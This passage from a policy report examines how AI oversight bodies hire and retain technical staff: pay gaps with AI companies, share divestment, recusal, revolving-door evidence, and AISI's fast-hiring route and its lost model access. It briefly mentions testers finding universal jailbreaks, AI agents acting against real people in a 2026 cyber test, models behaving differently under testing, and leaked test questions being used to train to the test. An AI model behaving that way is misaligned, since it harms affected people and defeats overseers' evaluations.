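Japan's new nuclear regulator seems to have improved its independence faster than its skill. Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016) describes a 12-day review of the regulator by 17 IAEA experts in 2016. They found that it had shown independence and transparency, which the old agency had lacked, but still needed to improve its inspections and its staff's competence. Japan had tightened its safety requirements but had hardly changed the law on site inspections.

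The no-return rule may be one reason for the shortage of skill. JAIF, a nuclear industry association, reported that advisers said the rule made it harder to hire highly qualified people. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, and the industry has an interest in a weaker rule. But the claim is plausible, because a young official who joins the regulator gives up many of the jobs a ministry career would normally offer.

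The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Recruitment, Training and Retaining of Personnel for the Regulatory Body* (2024) mentions other difficulties, including the public's lasting aversion to the nuclear industry, a fall in the number of university courses, and Japanese employers' habit of hiring new graduates at a fixed time each year. In April 2022, 44% of the regulator's staff were at least 50 years old and only 13% were under 30. About 31% had come from the economy and science ministries, 20% from the inspection organisation that parliament created after the TEPCO scandal, and 26% from industry. Only 17% had joined as new graduates.

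The rule stops staff from returning to certain ministries, but it doesn't stop companies from lending people to the regulator. The Japanese campaign group CNIC complained in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that the number of staff on loan from private companies had risen significantly since 2012. Some of them work in the licensing department. Loaned staff are a small share of the regulator's 1,064 employees, and they are not allowed to handle matters that concern their own company. That limit is sensible, but a loaned engineer may still hesitate to set a strict rule for all operators when it would also bind their employer.

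Japan changed its regulator's ministry, its career rules and its safety requirements at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much difference the no-return rule made. The case is stronger evidence that a regulator can become more independent in a few years and still have too few experts a decade later.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a wrong reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model as safe in 2017.

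The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to approve work on new aircraft on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Delegating makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the design best, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough people to repeat their work. But it meant the FAA relied on Boeing's employees to tell it what deserved a closer look.

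After an 18-month investigation, the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development and that key FAA officials did not know this. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual still had the earlier, weaker version in mind.

Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test but did not report it to the agency. More skilled FAA staff might have asked better questions about how MCAS could fail, but they could not have assessed a test they didn't know about.

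In other cases, managers at the FAA overruled engineers who understood the danger. The engineers wanted Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder cables better against debris from a broken engine, but the managers sided with the company. That decision did not cause either crash, but it shows that expertise is of little use if managers can set it aside to keep a project on schedule.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The agency had the estimate and the legal power to ground the aircraft, so it failed at this stage because of poor judgement or a lack of independence.

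In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve the company employees who work on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with them can face penalties. The Act also limits how far the FAA can delegate decisions on critical design features before it has reviewed them, and authorises money to hire more specialists.

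Most of these changes deal with access to information and pressure from employers, which fits the causes of the crashes better than hiring alone would have. But in 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work could still face retaliation. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI company could come under similar pressure.

### Where AI differs

All three regulators could refuse permission for a product or stop its use, which AISI and the US testing centre cannot do. The cases therefore provide little evidence about what experts can achieve without legal power, though Japan's case shows that a regulator may fail to use the power it has. The EU AI Office is closer to these regulators because it can order a company to withdraw a model.

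AI also has no settled test standards. An FDA statistician can check a drug trial against accepted methods, and an FAA engineer can cite written rules for aircraft. An AI evaluator has far fewer standards to cite, which makes interference harder to prove. Japan's reactor laws had a similar gap in standards.

AI also changes faster. The FDA's deadline for a standard drug was 10 months, while AISI planned in 2024 to complete its light round of tests in one to two weeks. If deadlines did make drug reviews less reliable, AI evaluators have more reason to worry. A company can also change a model after the tests, much as Boeing changed MCAS after FAA staff had learned about an earlier version. An overseer therefore needs to hear about important changes and have staff who can judge which ones are important. Its staff will probably need more than the 20 days of training a year that the FDA recommended,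 because their knowledge will go out of date sooner.

A few companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models. The FDA can recruit from hospitals and universities, and Japan's nuclear regulator drew about half of its staff from ministries and a public inspection body. An AI overseer has fewer places to recruit from, and developers control the unreleased models its staff would learn on. A ban on returning to industry, modelled on Japan's no-return rule, could therefore deter a much larger share of qualified candidates than it would in nuclear safety.

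## What pay and conflict rules does hiring from AI companies require?

A government body that oversees AI can attract experts without matching what AI companies pay, but it has to narrow the gap, hire quickly and offer work that people can't do elsewhere. Staff who own shares in an AI company should sell them before they assess any company's models. A long ban on returning to industry is harder to justify, because it would deter many good candidates and the evidence that regulators are lenient with future employers is mixed.

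### The pay gap

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026). It can exceed the usual civil service scale by adding a technical allowance to the ordinary salary. At the highest level, the allowance (£73,475) is larger than the base salary (£71,525). AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which adds about £20,700 a year at that level. But most recruits earn well below the maximum. AISI expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000 for the advertised post, which involved studying whether models behave differently when they are being tested.

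Senior leaders earn more. In June 2026 AISI offered a new co-leader £230,000 to £240,000 (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). An ordinary engineer can earn more than that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, an advert for a London job, offered a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares. A later advert for a London research engineer, Built In's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, gave a range of £260,000 to £630,000. Someone on £95,000 at AISI who got that job would earn at least 2.7 times as much, before any shares.

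CAISI's top salary is close to AISI's. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a February job listing, offered $121,785 to $197,200. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed $120,579 to $195,200 for a post at the same two grades in December 2025. The difference of about 1% is consistent with a small annual pay rise.

The EU AI Office pays its contract staff much less. A technology specialist with ten years' experience would start on €5,034 a month, or about €60,400 a year. This figure is based on the salary scale in the Official Journal's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025) and the European Defence Agency's explanation, in *Remuneration* (2025), of how experience determines where a recruit starts on it. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027,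 some of them for technology specialists.

EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, so they keep more of their salary than these figures suggest. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, calculates that someone on that salary in Frankfurt would take home €4,051 a month, or €4,878 with the allowance for people who have moved from another country. Pay in Brussels is slightly lower. The AI Office also employs temporary agents, who earn more than contract staff. A vacancy notice from the European Commission (2025) covered grades with starting salaries that now range from €6,153 to €14,604 a month.

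The best recent figure for industry pay comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. Shares accounted for $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion total, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. Without the shares, the average is about $450,000 a year.

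The table shows Anthropic's average cost as a multiple of each government salary, converted at $1.34 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro. The EU figures are starting salaries.

| Post | Annual pay | Anthropic's cost, with shares | Anthropic's cost, without shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | 7–15 times | 2.3–5.2 times |
| AISI chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 | 4 times | 1.4–1.5 times |
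| CAISSI technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | 7–11 times | 2.3–3.7 times |
| EU AI Office contract specialist | €53,400–€77,300 | 14–20 times | 5.0–7.2 times |
| EU AI Office temporary agent | €73,800–€175,200 | 6–15 times | 2.2–5.2 times |

These multiples are rough. Anthropic's costs include benefits and payroll taxes, which the government salaries leave out, so the table somewhat overstates the gap. But it uses an average for all of Anthropic's staff, and the most sought-after researchers earn far more. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, some pay packages are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

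No government is likely to pay its evaluators $1.28 million a year, so it is more useful to ask whether a smaller rise, of perhaps a third, would attract better people.

### What higher pay does

The best evidence on how pay affects recruitment comes from Mexico, where the government was hiring development workers for some of the country's poorest areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise a monthly salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos. Applicants then took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation. The sample was 1,920 people from 106 localities, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*.

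The higher salary attracted more able applicants, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no evidence that they were less motivated to serve the public. It also made people more likely to accept a job. The researchers estimated a labour supply elasticity of about 2, meaning that a 10% higher salary increased the number of people willing to take the job by about 20%. Higher pay was especially useful for filling posts in the least attractive places.

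The researchers assigned the salaries at random, so other differences between the sites are unlikely to explain these results. But the study measured who applied and who accepted, not how well they later did the job. The higher salary was also only a third above the lower one. A similar rise would take an AISI researcher from £95,000 to about £125,000, still less than half of the lowest salary in Anthropic's later advert. An elasticity from rural Mexico can't predict how many people would accept an offer that far below their alternative.

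A common worry is that higher pay attracts people who care more about money than about the work. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found some support for this in a Ugandan experiment that varied what candidates for a new job as a village health promoter heard about their likely earnings. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill, but they also led people to think the job did less for the community. This discouraged the most public-spirited candidates, who tended to stay longer and perform better when hired.

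*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea in Zambia, where the government was recruiting health workers for a new post. The adverts emphasised career prospects in some districts and helping the community in others, while the pay was the same in both. The career adverts attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented applicants, whom the selection panels mostly rejected. The health workers hired in the career districts were just as public-spirited as the others and made 29% more household visits. Child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

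The two experiments' results differ partly because the Ugandan candidates knew little about the job and used the pay to guess what it was like. A researcher considering AISI can read its published work and talk to people who have worked there. AISI also pays so far below industry that candidates would not see the job as a way to get rich. The worry about motivation therefore seems weak for AI overseers at salaries near current levels, and the Zambian study suggests that a careful selection panel would address much of it.

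US financial regulators show that a government can exempt a technical agency from its ordinary pay scale. Congress exempted several bank regulators in 1989 but did not exempt the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, until 2002. *SEC Operations* (GAO, 2002) reported that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover fell after the exemption, but a stock market crash had also reduced the number of well-paid private jobs, so pay probably explains only part of the fall.

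Congress has made smaller exemptions too. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* lets a senior official at the Department of Energy appoint up to 60 technical staff outside the civil service laws. Their basic pay can be up to about 15% above CAISSI's top salary, and the official can make some additional payments. A similar rule could cover a body the size of CAISSI, but staff hired this way could lose those laws' protections. AISI's allowance is a better model in this respect because it adds to an ordinary civil service salary without changing the rest of the job.

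US agencies can also do more under existing law. They can use most pay and hiring flexibilities without approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), according to its *Human resources flexibilities for recruiting and retaining information technology*, which also covers AI staff. They do need OPM's approval for higher special pay rates.

### Model access, mission and short tours

Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Gailmard and Patty's theory calls such people zealots. Their choice shows that some experts will accept lower pay, but it doesn't show how many others the salary deterred from applying.

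AISI offers several things that a company can't easily match. Its staff can test unreleased models from more than one developer and study records of the models' step-by-step reasoning. An engineer at one company rarely sees a rival's unreleased model. The institute also advertises ample computing power, freedom from commercial pressure, opportunities to publish, and direct contact with the prime minister's office.

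Governments can buy computing power, but they depend on AI companies for early access to models. If a company withdrew that access, it would prevent a test and make AISI a less attractive employer. A legal right of access would therefore help with recruitment as well as testing.

Slow hiring can lose candidates even when the offer is good. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates for the EU AI Office had taken other jobs during a hiring process that lasted several months. Oversight bodies also lose staff to each other. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

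In its 2026 listing, the US centre, then called CAISI, used a faster method called direct-hire authority, which agencies can use when candidates are in very short supply. The agency sends everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager without rating or ranking them first. This saves time, but it removes the comparison between candidates unless the manager gives them all the same practical test.

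Faster hiring and higher pay don't help if there are no vacancies or the best candidate isn't eligible. On 30 September 2026, CAISI listed all six of its teams as not hiring, and it employs only US citizens. The AI Office's contract posts are open only to EU citizens. AISI may be able to hire technical staff of any nationality, which would give it a much larger pool of candidates.

Some AISI staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", after which they expect to return to industry or research. A short tour makes low pay much easier to accept.

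**Example – the cost of a tour (invented figures)**

A researcher earns $900,000 a year at an AI company. An overseer offers $200,000, so each year there costs the researcher $700,000.

A recruit gives up 2 × $700,000 = $1.4 million in pay over a two-year tour, and would give up $7 million over a ten-year career. Raising the government salary from $200,000 to $300,000 would reduce the two-year loss to $1.2 million, or by 14%. Shortening the tour to one year at the $200,000 salary would reduce it by half.

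The overseers' contracts already allow fairly short stays. The CAISI post could last up to four years without another competition, and the EU contracts start at one year and can last up to six. In AISI's advert for a chief research officer, the expected minimum stay is only one year.

The disadvantage of short tours is that people leave just as they are becoming most useful. Someone on a one-year tour may spend the first three months learning how the overseer works and the last three looking for another job. Overseers could use tours for specialists in the newest methods and pay more to keep the people who run the tests from year to year. A researcher on a tour also knows from the first day that their next employer may be a company whose models the overseer tests.

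### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Government staff who plan to leave for industry could go easy on a company to win its favour, or be tougher to show their skill. Economists have found evidence of both.

*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. It measured how tough the results were using outcomes such as how much money the SEC recovered and whether criminal charges followed. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues, probably because these firms want lawyers who know how to win such cases. However, there was some evidence of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington.

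In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

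*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial companies' measured risk fell in the quarter after they hired former regulators, and found little evidence that the regulators had gone easy on them beforehand. This suggests that the companies hired them for their skill. But a company that has just decided to reduce its risks may hire a former regulator to help, in which case the new employee did not cause the whole drop in risk.

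*Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, examines how much regulators value being able to leave for another employer. Senior US officials whose base salary is above a threshold may not contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer for one year after they leave. The researchers found that an unusually large number of officials earned just below the threshold, and concluded that many had held down their own pay to avoid the restriction. In agencies with broad regulatory powers and close contact with high-paying industries, about a third of regulators did this, giving up about 5% of what they could have earned. This behaviour shows how much they wanted to keep their options open, but it is weaker evidence that they regulated more leniently.

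The results differ mainly because the jobs differ. An SEC lawyer who wins a difficult case can show other employers a public success, and the firm that hires the lawyer is usually not the company the lawyer took to court. A patent examiner who correctly rejects an application gets little public credit, and the firm that wanted the patent may be the one hiring.

AI evaluators do some work of each kind. Finding a way past a model's safeguards shows a skill that AI companies want, so a researcher who hopes to work at one has a reason to try harder. Judging a company's safety case is more like examining a patent. The company may never publish the case, few people can tell whether the evaluator was too generous, and the company could be the evaluator's next employer. AISI also keeps much of its research private, so there is less of a public record to check.

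This suggests putting the strictest safeguards on private judgements. Each safety case could be assessed separately by two people, at least one of whom has never worked for the company and isn't looking for a job there. An overseer could also publish its main conclusions. Both measures need more staff, but neither discourages recruits from industry.

These four studies are all about people who leave a regulator for industry, so they provide little evidence about people who go the other way, such as an engineer who leaves an AI company to join AISI. This engineer might defend former colleagues' work, or might know where its weaknesses are. An overseer can't easily measure old loyalties, but it can find out whether the engineer still owns shares in the company.

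### Selling shares

AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor and an early backer of Anthropic. When he became head of the taskforce that later turned into AISI, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models or tools to make them safer, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

The sale turned out to be costly. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, according to The New York Times, and $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. A $10,000 stake from the start of 2023 would have grown to $3.75 million if the company had issued no new shares in between. It did issue new shares, so early investors gained less than that, but the gain was still enormous. Hogarth called the sale an "expensive" choice but the right one.

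The rule worked, because without the sale the chair of a body that tests Anthropic's models would have had a fortune that depended on their success. Other possible conflicts remained. UK government records show that Hogarth was still a partner at Plural, an investment firm, and a director of several technology companies. DSIT, the department then responsible for the taskforce, agreed other measures to deal with his outside interests. It gave a parliamentary committee a summary of the agreement but kept the full text confidential because it was commercially sensitive, so outsiders had to trust that the measures were adequate. A government could publish the names of the companies whose shares an official has sold, even if it keeps the amounts private.

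The sums are larger for someone who works at an AI company now. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that Anthropic's employees held an average of about $44 million each in shares when the company listed. A few very large holdings raise this average, so a typical employee has less.

A recruit who sells shares keeps the money, and so gives up only any future rise in the price, while avoiding any fall. Hogarth's sale looks expensive because Anthropic did extraordinarily well, which nobody could have been sure of in 2023. A recruit may also have to pay tax sooner, but US law lets federal staff who have to sell postpone tax on the gain if they put the money into government bonds or broad investment funds. Any shares that an employee loses by resigning early would be lost even if the overseer had no rule on divestment.

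The stock market listing makes shares easier to sell, though not immediately. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with $44 million in shares could sell $4.4 million at first and $15.4 million later, but would have to wait longer to sell the remaining $24.2 million. If the same limits apply to people who leave, an overseer that required new hires to sell all their shares before starting work could not hire them for some time. It would do better to set a deadline for the sale and keep them off certain work until then.

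An overseer also has to know what its staff own. Recruits to the CAISI post have to file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and again every year. This requirement deters almost no recruits, and the annual reports cover shares that staff buy after they join.

### Stepping aside from decisions

Recusal lets officials keep an outside interest but bars them from decisions that affect it. It is the easiest rule for a recruit to accept because it does not require selling anything. However, the overseer loses that person's help when it may need that help most. Suppose an overseer has four cyber specialists and three of them own shares in the same AI company. When that company has a new model to test, only one specialist can work on it.

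Recusal also works badly in an industry with so few leading companies. An evaluator who owns shares in one of them could gain from a harsh report on a rival, so they would have to step aside from testing its rivals' models as well as its own. This would exclude them from most of the frontier model testing they were hired to do.

Recusal is even less suitable for the person in charge of an agency. In September 2026, Matt Clifford took a senior job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any matters involving the company, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest.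 She asked ministers whether they would ever consider a conflict too large for recusal to solve.

Matt Clifford announced his resignation as chair of ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, even though a government department had approved the arrangement (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). He agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a replacement (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Ministers also faced questions in a letter about whether their checks were rigorous enough to catch such conflicts before approving an appointment (UK Parliament, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*).

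The conflict would have been worse at AISI, which tests AI models, than at ARIA, which funds research. A chair who leaves the room when the board discusses one company still influences the budget, the choice of risks to study and the careers of everyone who stays. Recusal is reasonable for a junior evaluator who is waiting to sell some shares, but the head of an overseer should have no financial interest in the companies it tests.

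An evaluator who is discussing a job with a company should also step aside from work involving that company. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners were most lenient when firms were hiring, which is a good reason for this rule. The recusal lasts only as long as the discussions, so it should deter few people from joining.

### Waiting before returning to industry

A cooling-off period limits what officials can do for a time after they leave. The mildest version stops them from lobbying their old agency, and the strictest stops them from working for any company the agency oversees.

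The strict version would be very expensive for AI evaluators. Someone who had to wait two years before joining Anthropic, where the average employee costs $1.28 million a year, would give up about $2.6 million, less whatever they earned in the meantime. An overseer would have to compensate its staff for this or recruit mainly people who never intended to work in industry. Japan's no-return rule, which seems to have put off some nuclear experts, is milder because it lets staff join private companies.

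A lobbying ban is a much smaller burden on recruits, because most engineers don't want to lobby anyone. But it can still matter, since the officials in Kalmenovitz and colleagues' study gave up some pay to avoid a limit of this kind. Overseers should also check whom their rules cover. The pay threshold for the US one-year limit was about $197,000 in 2026, almost exactly the top of CAISSI's advertised range. Part of that range is a location supplement, which doesn't count towards the threshold, so the limit probably doesn't cover most of the centre's evaluators.

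How long a limit should last depends on what it is meant to protect. If the aim is to keep a company from learning a government's secrets, a fairly short limit may be enough, because information about AI goes out of date quickly. When Rishi Sunak wanted to become an adviser to Anthropic after leaving office as prime minister, the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had not had access to official information for 14 months, so what he knew was less likely to be current. But it added that it was hard to show that all of it was obsolete.

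If a former evaluator who knows the questions in an overseer's private test joins an AI company, the company could train its next model to answer them. Making the evaluator wait a year before taking the job would prevent this only if the overseer also replaced the questions during that year. A permanent duty of confidentiality would protect the questions better and still let the evaluator take the job.

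A waiting period is also a weak defence against favours, because a company can reward a lenient evaluator with a job after the period ends, and the prospect of that job may influence the evaluator long before then. A second evaluator who checks the work is more likely to catch undue leniency while the overseer can still correct it.

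## How did Britain staff its AI Security Institute, and what did that achieve?

Britain staffed the AI Security Institute (AISI) by letting it skip open competition for some specialist jobs, as long as it tested the candidates and reported whom it had hired. AISI has roughly tripled its technical staff since May 2024, and other governments now use its software. But it has no legal right to see a model, and in autumn 2026 it lost early access to new American models for 17 days.

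### Hiring in about a week

British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates entry to the civil service, can grant exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 if the needs of the service justify them.

AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted normally went from application to onboarding in about one week. AISI's department also argued that the team had to start work quickly and could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

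AISI's high salaries made hiring through an ordinary exception slow. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* says the Commission must approve an exceptional appointment in advance if the salary reaches the minimum for senior civil service pay band 2, normally a director's grade. Below that level, departments can usually make exceptions themselves for up to two years, according to a Commission review (2024). An AISI engineer may earn as much as a director without managing anyone, so AISI would have had to seek approval for each of its best-paid recruits.

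The Commission's solution was a "class approval", which covers a type of job before anyone knows who will fill it. The process works like this:

1. The department explains why it needs a certain type of specialist and why open competition would be difficult.
2. The Commission allows a limited number of appointments and sets conditions on the roles and on how AISI fills them.
3. AISI gives candidates several technical and behavioural interviews.
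4. AISI appoints the people it wants without asking the Commission about each one.
5. AISI reports the appointments, and the Commission checks that they met the conditions and publishes the names of those at or above pay band 2.

**Example – hiring one engineer (invented figures)**

Suppose AISI interviews an engineer and decides on Wednesday to hire her. If the Commission takes ten working days to approve the appointment, AISI cannot make a firm offer for two weeks. An AI company offers her a job that Friday, and she takes it.

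With a class approval already in place, AISI can make its offer on Thursday.

The Civil Service Commission allowed AISI only a small number of posts at first and raised the limit as AISI improved its reporting. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments that departments reported between April and October 2025. AISI made 15 of them, all for 24 months. Those hires included its heads of testing and alignment, several software and research engineers, and a chief information security officer. The other 18 people were on secondment, lent to the government by another employer.

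### Is this still merit hiring?

AISI's hiring route still requires candidates to show that they can do the job, which is the central part of merit hiring, but it drops the requirement to let everyone compete. That is a real loss, because a panel that interviews only one candidate cannot tell whether a better one was available.

Someone appointed by exception may still have competed for the job. AISI advertises at least some of its jobs, and the Commission counts secondments as exceptions even when the person won an open competition. The published list gives each person's job title and length of appointment, but not how many others applied. Adding that number would show whether AISI uses class approvals to finish a competition faster or to avoid holding one.

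An outside view of the interviews would also help. The Commission calls AISI's assessments "robust", but it helped design the scheme and was describing its own success.

Patronage is a real danger because a minister's allies can enter the civil service through the same kind of legal exception as an engineer. In a 2024 dispute that was not about AISI, critics accused the new Labour government of cronyism after departments gave several senior civil service jobs to people with links to the party. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reported that the Commission reviewed the exceptions departments had made in July and August and was "largely satisfied" with their processes. Departments had made considerably fewer of these appointments than in earlier years.

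A class approval makes it harder for a department to invent a job for a friend, because the Civil Service Commission approves the type of job first. A "bulk approval", by contrast, covers a group of people whom the department has already named. Since reviewing its own procedures, the Commission has also published a monthly list of the exceptions it approves. This helps, although the list leaves out lower-paid staff (pay band 2 and below) and anyone whose name is confidential.

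More safeguards would be easy to add. The department could confirm that no minister or political adviser had suggested the candidate. The Commission could publish the number of posts each class approval allows, which would guard against the kind of overuse seen in the US customs service. These safeguards matter more now that the Commission has extended the scheme to other organisations. The Commission's follow-up to its 2024 review gives some reason for concern, because by the end of 2025 only about half of the organisations it regulates had fully adopted its recommendations on exceptions.

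The 24-month limit protects the public from a bad appointment, and the Commission must approve any extension for staff on senior pay. But the limit weakens job security. The first of the 15 appointments will end around spring 2027, and AISI could lose its heads of testing and alignment at almost the same time. As Gailmard and Patty's theory predicts, short contracts give staff less reason to learn skills that only government needs. Before the contracts end, AISI could make the most important jobs permanent and fill them by open competition. By then it would know the work better and be under less pressure to hire within a week.

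### How large is AISI?

Reports of AISI's size range from about 100 people to about 250. The best official figure is more than 100 technical staff, from the July annual report of DSIT (2026), the science department that AISI belonged to. Reports of about 100 staff in total probably omit the word "technical". A total of about 250 could also be right if it includes managers, policy officials and administrators, but not all of them would be able to test a model.

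The team has grown quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, counted more than 30 researchers. The class approvals probably helped, but AISI also paid more than the usual civil service scale and offered access to unreleased models, so it is impossible to say how much difference the faster hiring made.

The taskforce that became AISI began with £100 million in 2023. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a government spokesperson has since called AISI the best-funded institute of its kind in the world. That claim does not include a figure for AISI's annual spending.

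At the institute's salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, 100 technical staff would cost between £6.5 million and £14.5 million a year, before pensions. Raising those salaries by a third would add less than £5 million a year. This is not much for a government, so the civil service's pay rules may be a bigger obstacle to higher pay than the cost.

### What the staff have achieved

By July 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A team without specialists could not have tested so many models, but the number doesn't measure how thorough the tests were, because a week of automated tests and a month of attacks by experts would each count as one model tested.

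Finding flaws is a better measure of what AISI has achieved. In March 2026, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens, but they cite DSIT's annual report, so their figure does not independently confirm the government's claim.

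It is harder to know how many of these flaws the companies fixed. Narayan said in a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that officials work with developers to fix weaknesses before many people use the models. He was announcing AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. According to CIR Magazine's summary of the report, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, AISI's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. But finding a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, took them longer than it had on earlier models, where they had needed only minutes.

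Safeguards have therefore improved while AISI has been testing them. The companies also have their own security teams and commercial reasons to stop misuse, so the improvement isn't all due to AISI. AISI could make its contribution clearer by publishing each year how many serious flaws it reported, how many the companies fixed before release, and how many they left in place. It wouldn't need to describe the flaws.

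The best evidence of AISI's technical skill is that other experts use its work. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, now use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models. These users don't have to choose British software and would notice if it were poor. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research and good practice with its Australian counterpart, and in June it released more of the software behind its tests.

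AISI's worst known failure was the 2026 cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people. AISI had hired a chief information security officer through a class approval the year before, but one senior appointment was not enough to make the test safe. The institute published an account of what it changed afterwards. That openness is encouraging, but AISI should not be the only body that investigates its own accidents. An aviation regulator does not usually make the final judgment on a crash that its own inspectors helped to cause, and an outside body could investigate AISI's accidents in the same way.

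### Losing access to American models

AISI's expertise is of little use if it cannot access the models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or that companies will report incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If AISI found a serious danger but the company thought its safeguards were good enough, the company could still release the model.

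In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The government replied that AISI was still working closely with the company. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

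The Trump administration then reversed its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the request and its reversal. A company could have released a new model in that time without any British test.

The White House did not complain about the quality of AISI's tests, and better engineers or higher salaries would not have changed its request. Skilled staff may still help AISI in the long run, because companies have more reason to cooperate with testers who find flaws that their own staff missed. But a foreign government can overrule a company that wants to cooperate.

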